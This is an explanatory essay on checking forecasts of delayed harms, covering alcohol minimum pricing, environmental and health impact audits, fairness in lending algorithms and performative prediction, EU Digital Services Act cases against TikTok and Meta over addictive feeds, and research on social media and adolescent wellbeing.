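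The policy probably reduced deaths, since the estimate hardly changed when the researchers varied their method (11.6% to 13.8%) or left out the pandemic (13.1%). The size of the reduction is less certain. If deaths were unusually high just before the policy began, the true figure could well be near the bottom of the interval, which is roughly what the Sheffield team had forecast.

Nobody will be able to test the forecast for the twentieth year properly, because Scotland raised the minimum price to 65 pence per unit in September 2024, in the policy's seventh year. Holmes, Morris and colleagues (2026) model that increase with a newer simulation in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol*, and point out that a minimum price must rise with inflation to stay effective. The original forecast used 2014 prices, so the 50 pence minimum was already weaker than the modelled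 one when it took effect in 2018, and inflation weakened it further each year.

### How often environmental forecasts come true

A detailed comparison like this is unusual. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, refers to only "a handful of studies" that have tried to check the accuracy of impact predictions.

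The most informative audit is Paul Culhane's study of American environmental impact statements, published in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). His team read 29 statements from the 1970s, on projects such as dams, roads and housing estates, and found 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter contained a number, and only one gave a numerical probability. The team then looked for evidence on 239 of the forecasts in official records and 120 interviews.

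Sixty-five forecasts, or 27%, were close to what happened, and only 15 were plainly wrong. But another 64 were consistent with the outcome mainly because they were so vague. One statement said that schools in St Paul, Minnesota, had "sufficient capacity" for the children from a new housing development. Enrolment at the local school could have fallen or doubled without contradicting it. Most of the rest were too high, too low or impossible to judge against the normal variation in the data.

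The audit did cover some indirect effects. Engineers justified deepening a harbour channel near Boston by predicting that larger tankers would use it. After the work, arrivals of ships with a draught of 30 feet or more fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25, because the power station that was their main customer had closed. The engineers had predicted the channel itself correctly but not the demand for it. Culhane sorted forecasts by subject, not by the number of causal steps, so his results don't give an accuracy rate for indirect effects. Many economic and social forecasts depend on how people respond, and in the audit the economic ones did slightly worse than average and the social ones slightly better.

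A British audit from 2000, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. The auditors could not check 377 of them (44%). They judged 383 of the other 488 accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79% of the predictions they could check but only 44% of all 865.

R. C. Buckley's 1991 Australian audit found predictions less than 50% accurate, according to *Who's assessing the assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer. The article gives the sample as 181 impact statements, although a number that large may refer to individual predictions. The Australian result is lower than the British results, but each auditor had a different standard for "accurate", so the percentages do not show that Australian assessors were worse.

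Culhane thought the statements had value even when they were vague. Another contributor to the same volume had argued that a wrong quantitative forecast is better than an untestable qualitative one. Culhane replied that Congress wanted agencies to think about consequences and to expose their plans to public criticism, and he thought the remark about St Paul's schools perfectly sensible. This is a fair defence of the document as an aid to a single decision, but a poor defence of the practice over many decisions because, as Culhane also says, agencies cannot improve their next forecasts if they do not know how their projects turned out.

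### Plausible health forecasts

Health assessors have checked their predictions even less often. Veerman, Mackenbach and Barendregt (2007) argue in *Validity of predictions in health impact assessment* that such a check is seldom feasible. Effects take years, people move away, good data are scarce, and a prediction may change what happens, as when a council reads a warning about traffic and adds a crossing. Their argument is conceptual and not based on an audit, and they conclude that assessors usually have to make do with sound methods and plausible reasoning.

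A supermarket in Glasgow shows the limits of judging forecasts by their plausibility. In November 2001 Tesco opened a very large store in Springburn, one of the most deprived areas in the United Kingdom. Many public health researchers believed that poor access to shops contributed to poor diets, and a study of a similar store in Leeds had found that people who switched to it ate more fruit and vegetables. *Validating Health Impact Assessment*, by Petticrew, Cummins and colleagues, describes a survey of residents in Springburn and in Shettleston, an equally deprived part of the city, before the opening and a year after it.

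Consumption of fruit and vegetables rose by about a third of a portion a day in Springburn and by a similar amount in Shettleston, which had no new store. Without the second area, the researchers would have credited the supermarket with the whole improvement. The Leeds study had no comparison area, so its result may have had the same flaw. Petticrew and colleagues also gave about 45 public health students the details of the project and asked them to predict its effects. The students did well in general but rarely foresaw that diets would not change.

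The prediction about diet had a sensible mechanism and a published study behind it, so it would probably have passed a test of plausibility. Veerman and colleagues are right that assessors often have nothing better than plausibility to rely on. But plausibility alone gives little reason for confidence in a long chain of links that nobody has compared with results.

### What an AI forecast would need

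The Scottish forecast was testable because several helpful conditions coincided. AI assessments could meet some of them, though at present they seldom do.

The Sheffield team used years of purchase data to estimate how people respond to prices. AI companies have even more detailed records of how users respond to a new feature or a lower price, at least while those users are on the product. Those records contain little information about slower changes, such as those in doctors' skills or employers' hiring.

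Scotland and England also had good records of the outcome. Doctors in both countries record causes of death under an international classification, which includes conditions that only alcohol can cause. Health, school and payroll records may be just as reliable, but they rarely show who used an AI system, and hardly any of the harms they list could only have been caused by AI. This makes forecasts of job losses from AI hard to check, even where the employment figures are excellent.

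A comparison group is hard to find for a general-purpose model that people in most countries can use within days of its release, but easier to find for a tool that each hospital or school buys separately. The Polish colonoscopy study had no comparison clinics, but a health service could create them by introducing such a tool in a random half of its clinics a year before the rest.

That would require a fairly large study. Suppose doctors working without AI find an adenoma in 28% of examinations, and the health service wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of three percentage points. A common rule of thumb gives the number of examinations for each group:

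16 × 0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,600

The real number would be higher, because examinations by the same doctor tend to be similar. The main comparison in the Polish study had fewer than 800 examinations in each group. A national screening programme could collect enough, but a single clinic would take years, and by then the manufacturer might have replaced the software several times. Scotland's minimum price, by contrast, stayed at 50 pence for more than six years.

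Scotland also had a reason to find out whether the policy worked. Under the law's sunset clause, the policy would lapse unless Parliament voted to keep it. Beeston, Robinson and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluation of Minimum Unit Pricing of Alcohol* that this clause helped the law survive legal challenges, because it showed that the final decision would depend on the policy's impact. The evaluators therefore knew beforehand that Parliament would need evidence of that impact.

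Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires six elements, but none is a numerical forecast or a later comparison with results. A hospital or bank could therefore comply with sentences as vague as the one about St Paul's schools.

This is probably the easiest condition to change, since it needs no new data, only a commitment before the purchase. A health service could predict that detection without AI will fall by no more than three points in the first year, name the comparison clinics, and agree to suspend the tool if the fall is larger.

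## A lending algorithm that can harm the borrowers it approves

A lender that tests its algorithm for fairness usually compares decisions, for example whether it approves Black and white applicants at the same rate. The test doesn't measure how the loan later changes the borrower's finances. Repaying raises the borrower's credit score, which lenders use to predict repayment. Defaulting lowers it and may make it hard to borrow again, so an approval that the test counts as a benefit can harm the borrower later.

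*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models mathematically how a lending algorithm can harm the borrowers it approves, and much of the later formal work on delayed harm from algorithms builds on it. Researchers had already modelled some feedback effects, such as police recording more crime in the districts they watch most closely. Liu's team asked whether rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group leave that group better off later.

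### When a loan lowers a score

Suppose a borrower has a probability p of repaying, gains G points by repaying and loses L points by defaulting. The expected change in the borrower's score is:

pG − (1 − p)L

Liu and colleagues assume that a borrower's credit score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying would therefore lose 15 points on average (0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150 = −15). For a gain of G and a loss of L, the average change is zero when the chance of repayment is L ÷ (G + L). Here that is 150 ÷ 225, or two thirds, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is higher than that.

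Of 100 borrowers with a 60% chance of repaying, 60 gain 75 points each and 40 lose 150, so the mean score falls even though most of them do well. The model measures harm by the mean change in score, so it would class these loans as harmful on balance. Someone who cares more about the number of people helped might disagree.

The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money only on borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 80%. A bank that wants only profit therefore refuses everyone whose score a loan would lower on average, along with some people whom a loan would help. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that profit-seeking never lowers a group's mean score if the bank's break-even point is above the borrower's. That condition is plausible for a bank that loses the sum it lent and earns only interest, but less plausible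 for a lender with very high fees. If a default cost no more than a repaid loan earned, the lender would profit from anyone with better than even odds of repaying, including the borrowers with a 60% chance.

### How equal approval rates can overshoot

One common fairness rule, demographic parity, requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. Another, equal opportunity, requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

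An invented example shows how the first rule can backfire. In a small group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance, 20 have a 60% chance and 40 have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay, and the scores of those it refuses stay the same.

| Share of the group approved | Repayment chance of the last people approved | Change in the group's mean score |
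|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 60% | +9.0 |
| 75% | 40% | 0 |
| 80% | 40% | −3.0 |

Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes: improvement, stagnation and decline (also called active harm). With a break-even point of 80%, a bank seeking only profit would stop at the first row. At a 60% approval rate, the group still improves, but less than it would under the profit-only rule, the counterfactual baseline here. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm.

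Suppose the bank also serves a much larger group, and approves the 80% of its members who have a 90% chance of repaying. It could equalise the approval rates by lending less to the larger group, but it makes its money there. If the larger group makes up 82% of its customers, the bank loses less by approving 80% of both groups, which means making bad loans to the small one. The small group's mean score then falls by three points. This outcome becomes more likely as the small group's share of customers shrinks, because bad loans to a few people cost the bank little.

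As an alternative, Liu and colleagues suggest raising the disadvantaged group's mean score as far as possible within a fixed limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would aim for a 40% approval rate. To do this, it needs a good estimate of how loans change scores, but a regulator would need the same estimate to know whether equal approval rates do harm.

### Results on American credit scores

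Liu's team tested the rules on a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. The data included how often people at each score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. The simulated population was 82% white and 18% Black.

When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's expected mean score. Equal opportunity and profit-seeking did not, and they had similar effects on that group. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the rules lowered the score. The bank then needs a repayment chance of about 91% to break even on a loan, so it lends less to everyone, and equal approval rates do not lead it to approve applicants with scores as low as before.

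Equal opportunity is not always a safe substitute. The paper shows that it can also lead the bank to lend too much, or to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit. Which rule works best depends on how scores are spread within each group.

The harm is simulated using real scores. No bank applied these rules, and the 75 and 150 points are assumptions. The simulation shows that overshoot is possible with a realistic spread of scores, but not how often it happens. The modelled bank also sets a separate cut-off for each group, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge might face legal challenges.

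A rule that increases lending to a group is also more likely to help if the bank's score underestimates the group's ability to repay, because the bank then lends that group too little. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online platform and found that the platform's model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Lending more on that platform would therefore be safer for women than for Black borrowers. The audit covered only one company and examined pricing and profit, so it does not show what happened to borrowers' scores afterwards.

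### From one loan to a feedback loop

The 2018 model covers a single round of lending. Liu and colleagues thought that over longer periods the economy might matter more than the bank's choices. But people borrow repeatedly, and each round starts from the scores the previous one produced.

Suppose a lender approves everyone in a group with an average score of 600, of whom 60% repay, and that each additional 10 points of score raises the chance of repaying by two percentage points. The first round of loans lowers the average by 15 points to 585, so only 57% repay in the second round, which lowers the average by a further 22 points or so. By the fourth round, the average is 532 and 46% repay. In a second group that starts at 650, with 70% repaying, the average rises to 684 by the fourth round and 77% repay. The gap in repayment grows from 10 percentage points to about 30, although the lender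 approved everyone in both groups.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and three co-authors set out a general theory of such loops, which they called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a two-step cycle in which developers fit a model to data and the model's use then changes the data. A navigation app that recommends the fastest road may fill it with traffic. Social media feeds have a similar loop, since users can click only on what the system shows them.

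The usual response is to retrain the model on newer data. Under some conditions, retraining settles on a model that already fits the data its own use produces, which is called performatively stable. A stable model can still produce bad results for borrowers. If the lender in the example refuses anyone with less than even odds of repaying, it will refuse most of the first group in the fourth round, and under Liu's assumptions refusal leaves their scores unchanged. The lender's estimate that 46% of the group would repay is correct, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would miss that the lender's own loans had reduced the figure from 60%. In a related mathematical result, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from them.

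Harm to borrowers can improve a model's accuracy. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, simulated an extreme case in which repayment never raised a score and default lowered it by 150 points. As the lender approved more Black applicants with poor odds of repaying, more of them defaulted and their scores fell. On the next application the lender correctly refused many of them, so its measured accuracy rose while the group became less creditworthy. The improvement disappeared when the researchers counted only profits and losses on loans the lender had made.

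Simulations over several rounds have produced different results. *FairSense* (2025) describes a loop in which a lender approves both groups equally at first while the weaker group's scores decline. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), the weaker group's scores barely improved with either an ordinary or a fair model. Liu's model allows both outcomes, so the difference probably reflects different assumptions about penalties and cut-offs.

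### Changing the assumptions

Liu and colleagues assumed that a refusal does not affect a person's score, though they noted that a refused application can lower it, but only slightly compared with a default. In their main simulations, Valdrighi and colleagues used the same 2003 data and the same score changes for repayment and default, but assumed that a refusal lowers the score by 50 points. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying then loses 15 points on average from a loan, but would lose 50 if refused. If a refusal lowers the score by R points, the break-even chance of repaying is (L − R) ÷ (G + L), which is 44% here instead of 67%.

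Other simulations use different values. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) moves a borrower's score up or down by one unit. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) tracks wealth instead of scores and assumes that a default leaves the borrower no poorer.

| Simulation | Repayment | Default | Refusal | Loan beats refusal if the chance of repaying is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
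| Liu and colleagues | +75 | −150 | 0 | 67% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, small gain | +37.5 | −150 | −50 | 53% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, medium gain | +75 | −150 | −50 | 44% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues, large gain | +150 | −150 | −50 | 33% |
| *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* | +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Palit and colleagues (wealth) | Gain | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last column, calculated from the formula, shows how much the result depends on the researchers' assumptions. A loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying is harmful in the first row and beneficial in all the others. A 50-point penalty for refusal seems high. With a five-point penalty, Liu's threshold would fall only to 64%.

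Under their assumptions, Valdrighi and colleagues reached a more hopeful result than Liu's team. They gave the lender a range of compromises between its losses and the rejection rate of the worse-off group. In the medium case, if fairness got less than about 19% of the weight, some fairer policy would have left the lender, that group or both better off after the scores had changed, and neither worse off. One such policy lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the one for white applicants unchanged. The lender could gain because borrowers who repaid came back as better customers.

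But "better off" here means that the lender rejects fewer people, and their scores may not rise. The result also depends on how the lender pursues fairness. When it aimed to equalise the two groups' rejection rates, it also raised the cut-off for white applicants, and its own loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

People may also change their behaviour in response to a lender's decisions. Palit and colleagues built a simulator, Eutopia, in which groups that a lender keeps refusing gradually stop applying, so the lender receives no data that could correct its view of them. An algorithm trained for equal opportunity soon satisfied that rule and then behaved much like one trained only to maximise profit. Between 15 and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the researchers instead penalised the wealth gap between the groups, the algorithm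 closed the gap, lent to almost everyone and earned about two thirds of the maximum profit. That result depends partly on what the simulator assumes about default. If a failed loan costs the borrower nothing, lending to almost everyone cannot make anyone poorer, so the simulator cannot test for the harm that Liu's team described.

A person refused by one bank may borrow from another, so a single bank's decision may do less good or harm than the model implies. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) shows that several lenders can each be fair while the market as a whole is not. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of the good borrowers in both groups. For the first group, they use separate models with unrelated errors, so only 4% of good borrowers get no offer (0.2 × 0.2). For the second, they buy the same model, so 20% get no offer. Each lender passes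 an equal opportunity test, but the groups differ by 16 percentage points in access to credit. The same thing happened in the hiring example, where employers with the same program rejected the same people.

In experiments on loan data from Lending Club, a US online lender, making each simulated lender's model fairer often widened this gap. Gradwohl and colleagues count any offer to a good borrower as a benefit, so their model does not cover someone who takes out two loans and defaults on both.

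### Measuring the effect on real borrowers

Several of these studies used real data for the starting scores but relied on assumptions about what happened after the loan. Palit and colleagues explain that these assumptions are needed because historical credit records come from whatever approval rule the lender used at the time, so they cannot show how people would have responded to a different one. A live trial could, but to measure long-term harm a lender would have to use rules it expected to fail, which would be unethical and could break fair-lending law.

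*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that keeps the probability of choosing a model with unfair delayed effects below a limit the user sets. The method learns those effects from data on later outcomes, so a lender would have to collect such data first.

The law gives lenders little reason to do so. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, but a lender could treat applicants equally and still lower a group's credit scores. In the EU, Article 27 of the AI Act will require lenders to describe risks that would include falling scores, but a lender might try to comply by comparing approval rates instead.

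A lender could estimate how a loan affects borrowers near its cut-off without running a risky trial. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, except that only those above it get a loan. The lender could compare the two groups' scores a year or two later, and the difference would include any damage that refusal does. The estimate would hold only near the cut-off, and Valdrighi's fairer policy moved the cut-off by 75 points. But the lender could lower the cut-off in small steps and repeat the comparison each time, stopping when newly approved borrowers no longer did better than applicants just below the new cut-off.

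## Social media feeds under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest social media companies to look for harms that their services cause gradually, including through users' habits, whereas lenders have little legal reason to find out how a loan affects a borrower two years later. A social media company that searches poorly for these harms breaks the law even if nobody shows that its service injured anyone. In 2026 the European Commission invoked this duty against TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. It objected to features of their feeds, in which software chooses each new video or post partly based on how the user responded to earlier ones.

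### What Articles 34 and 35 require

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires providers of very large online platforms and search engines to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" any systemic risks in the EU that arise from the design, operation or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and also before introducing a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including ChatGPT, which the Commission has classed as a very large search engine.

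The Act does not define "systemic risk", a term to which the EU AI Act gives a different meaning. It lists four groups of risks instead, which Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) sets out:

- the spread of illegal content;
- actual or foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, including the rights of the child;
- actual or foreseeable harm to public debate, elections and public security;
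- actual or foreseeable harm in connection with gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing.

The list of risks in Article 34 includes foreseeable effects, so a provider cannot wait for proof that a harm has happened before assessing it. The article also covers how people use the service, so a provider cannot leave out a harm merely because users contribute to it by scrolling.

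Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the provider has identified. These can include changes to the service's design or its recommender system, the software that selects what each user sees. Under Article 37, the provider must pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can demand internal documents and fine a provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, so the assessor answers to a forum in Mark Bovens's sense.

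### February 2026: TikTok's addictive design

On 6 February 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings on four TikTok features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission issues preliminary findings when it suspects a breach but has not yet decided. The company can then examine the evidence and reply.

Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, explains why these features may work together. A user who keeps scrolling will sometimes reach a very enjoyable video but cannot predict when, as with a slot machine payout, and this uncertainty encourages another swipe. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the points at which a person might stop, and notifications bring back users who have stopped.

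According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users. It allegedly disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. TikTok presumably already had both figures, so missing data would not explain the alleged failure.

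Isola found that TikTok's 2023 assessment report identified ten systemic risks, none of which explicitly concerned excessive use. In 2024, a few months after the Commission opened its investigation, TikTok added a category for age-appropriate content and online wellbeing, citing measures such as a default screen-time setting of 60 minutes a day for minors. The Commission considers TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skills. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system.

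The Commission based its view on TikTok's risk reports and internal data, a review of scientific research, and interviews with specialists in fields such as behavioural addiction. At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that TikTok was by far the most used platform after midnight among children aged 13 to 18, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it.

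The spokesperson also said that most of TikTok's 170 million EU users were children. That cannot be right, because most would mean more than 85 million, and the EU has only about 80 million people under 18, including babies. The figures on night use are more relevant, but they measure use, which in Data & Society's terms is an impact rather than a harm. The harm would be whatever follows from lost sleep or lost control.

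TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

### July 2026: Instagram and Facebook

On 10 July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) alleges that Meta did not consider certain design features at all, including autoplay, infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations. This would be a more basic omission than in TikTok's case. The Commission also alleges that Meta disregarded available information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use.

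According to Isola, Meta explained in its 2025 risk reports that it did not give physical and mental wellbeing its own category because health effects could arise in every category. Instead, it raised a risk's severity score if the risk might cause psychological damage. This method can miss harms that fit no category. For example, distress from bullying can raise the score for bullying, but five hours a night of unobjectionable posts may have no category, and so no score to raise. Isola found no dedicated analysis of engagement-driven design in the reports and no specific measures against excessive use.

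The Commission relied on the same kinds of evidence as in TikTok's case. It concluded that users, including teenagers, could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, and that links to mental health resources on a separate "safety centre" page did little to address the design. It wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and base recommendations less on engagement signals such as clicks, likes and time spent.

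A Meta spokesperson, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission issues preliminary finding* (2026), said the findings did not accurately reflect the significant steps the company had taken to protect teenagers. That reply concerns Article 35, on mitigating risks, more than Article 34, on assessing them, because a company can take steps to protect teenagers without having studied whether its feed harms them.

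### November 2026: TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The findings of 6 November concern repeated exposure to similar videos. When someone watches a few weight-loss videos to the end, TikTok's "For You" feed treats this as a sign of interest and shows more. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". One such video is probably harmless, but officials argued that seeing hundreds in a row is harmful, particularly for young or vulnerable people.

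This is cumulative harm within a single person's feed, so a moderator who judges videos one at a time will miss it. It also resembles the lending loop, in which a bank's predictions came true partly because of its own loans. A feed's predictions of what a sad teenager will watch next may be very accurate because the feed has kept the teenager on that subject.

TikTok had identified some of this itself. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined its 2025 risk report, in which the company acknowledged that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm wellbeing even if every video follows the rules. But TikTok did not rate that risk separately. It gave a single set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges:

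| Step in TikTok's assessment | Rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before countermeasures | Medium-High |
| Risk after countermeasures | Medium |

The fall from Medium-High to Medium shows why the grouping matters. TikTok's main measure against repetition is "dispersion", which is meant to keep similar videos from appearing one after another. To support the lower rating, the company cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules, so the removals are not evidence of whether it works. The rating for the whole category could therefore have fallen even if repetition had not changed.

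Isola adds that TikTok gave little information about what users see after a first video, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme. TikTok also did not state how much repetition it tolerates. Readers of the report therefore cannot work out how the company arrived at its ratings for minors or adults.

The Commission tried to observe the sequence directly. Over two and a half years it developed its own testing tools and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers. Officials reported that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The investigators also obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and one official said that the testing had not really needed access to the exact algorithm.

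This is stronger evidence than the February figures on use because it concerns the mechanism that TikTok allegedly failed to study. It still shows exposure but not injury, and linking the two requires expert judgement and outside research. Officials also keep the test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which is sensible but prevents independent researchers from checking how the Commission defined "similar" videos.

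According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the remedies are for TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and regularly test the algorithm. A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety.

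### How far the cases have got

By November 2026, none of these three findings had led to a final decision. The Commission took about seventeen months to go from preliminary findings to a decision against X, and about ten months for the online shop Temu. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's addictive design would come between December 2026 and July 2027, and one on Meta between May and December 2027. Either company could then appeal.

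The Temu decision shows that a poor assessment can be punished in its own right. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) identifies the breach as Temu's failure to properly assess the risk that its sellers offered illegal products. Temu had relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own site, and had not properly examined how its recommender system might spread dangerous goods. The Commission had testers buy products, and a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests.

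That method will be hard to apply to a feed. A laboratory can test a charger in a day and compare the result with a legal standard, but no standard defines a safe number of dieting videos, and any harm may take months to appear. Part of the reasoning still applies, because Temu had to use evidence about its own service, and the Commission accuses TikTok and Meta of disregarding such evidence about theirs. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, notes the same pattern in an April finding on under-13s, in which the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary".

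### Is the law clear enough?

Julian Morgan supports action against addictive design but doubts that the findings would survive in court. His argument in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) starts from the principle of legality, which allows an authority to punish someone only for breaking a rule that was clear and foreseeable at the time. Articles 34 and 35 do not define addictive design or mention autoplay or infinite scroll. Morgan suggests that a lawyer at Meta could have read them closely without working out that autoplay had to be off by default.

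The Commission could have clarified this in advance. Article 35(3) allows it to publish guidelines on how to reduce particular risks, after a public consultation, but it has published none on addictive design. Morgan expects a court to give this omission great weight. He suspects that the Commission knows its position is weak and is using the findings as leverage, because a company facing years of litigation may prefer to offer changes that the Commission can make binding.

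But the companies had more warning than the two articles alone provide. Recital 83, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions". In December 2023 the European Parliament asked the Commission to deal with addictive design under these same articles. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on Article 28, which protects minors on all platforms. Those guidelines recommend turning autoplay off by default for minors and not exposing them to endless scrolling, as Verfassungsblog noted in its earlier analysis.

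None of this fully answers Morgan. A recital helps interpret a rule but cannot add a new one, and a resolution of Parliament does not bind companies. The Article 28 guidelines came after TikTok had written its 2023 and 2024 assessments, and they only encourage platforms to extend the protection to adults.

His objection is much stronger against the remedies than against the findings on assessment. A company that must assess how its design affects wellbeing can tell without a guideline that minors' use after midnight is relevant. TikTok would struggle to argue otherwise, because in its own reports it added online wellbeing as a risk in 2024 and named Concentrated Content in 2025. A court could, without contradiction, uphold a fine for an inadequate assessment and rule that the Commission had no clear basis for banning infinite scroll.

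Measures that shorten visits also conflict with how the companies earn money, because they reduce advertising revenue. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, so any restriction on that freedom has to be proportionate. The Commission rejected this defence when X raised it in a case about its misleading verification badges. The defence may be harder to dismiss for a feed, because changing how the feed works affects far more of the service than changing a badge. How large an intervention is proportionate also depends on how much harm the feed does.

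### Whether social media harms adolescents

Researchers have argued for a decade about whether social media harms teenagers' wellbeing. Most of the early evidence came from surveys that asked teenagers how much time they spent online and how they felt. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed three large surveys in thousands of defensible ways, so that no single choice of method determined the answer. Teenagers who used more technology reported slightly lower wellbeing, but technology use explained very little of the variation in wellbeing.

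Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same surveys in *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health*, separating social media from television and other screens, and girls from boys. The association for girls was considerably stronger. This comparison seems more useful, since nobody proposes to regulate all screens together. But neither analysis can show causation, because unhappy teenagers may go online more.

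Experiments deal with that problem by assigning people at random. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks in 2018. A later experiment, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), compared six weeks of deactivation with one week among about 35,000 users before the 2020 US election. Both found small improvements in self-reported well-being, and exploratory analysis in the later one suggested that the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25.

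*Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) uses a natural experiment, meaning a change that the researchers did not arrange. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, which allowed a comparison between students at colleges that already had it and students at colleges that did not. Mental health worsened after Facebook arrived, by roughly a fifth as much as it typically does after a job loss.

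Christopher Ferguson (2024), the best-known sceptic of the experimental evidence, pooled 27 experiments in *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health?* and found an average effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and others replied that he had combined experiments lasting a few days, in which people may miss their phones, with ones lasting several weeks.

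| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orben and Przybylski | 355,358 adolescents with more or less technology use | Use explains at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing |
| Twenge and colleagues | Girls with more or less social media use | Correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, or 1 to 4% of the variation |
| Braghieri and colleagues | US students with and without Facebook at their college | 0.085 standard deviations worse |
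| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | US adults, four weeks without Facebook | 0.09 standard deviations better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | US users, six weeks without an app instead of one | 0.060 (Facebook) and 0.041 (Instagram) standard deviations better |
| Ferguson | 27 pooled experiments | 0.088 standard deviations, not significant |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. Ferguson's average effect is almost the same as the effects his opponents cite, so the two sides disagree less about its size than about whether it is real and whether it matters.

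An effect of 0.06 standard deviations would be hard to notice in one person, but it could matter across a population. Suppose 10% of ten million teenagers have mental health scores low enough to count as poor. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score falls by 0.06 standard deviations, the share rises to about 11.1%, adding roughly 110,000 teenagers. If the whole effect instead falls on a vulnerable minority, the average is a poor measure of how badly off that minority is.

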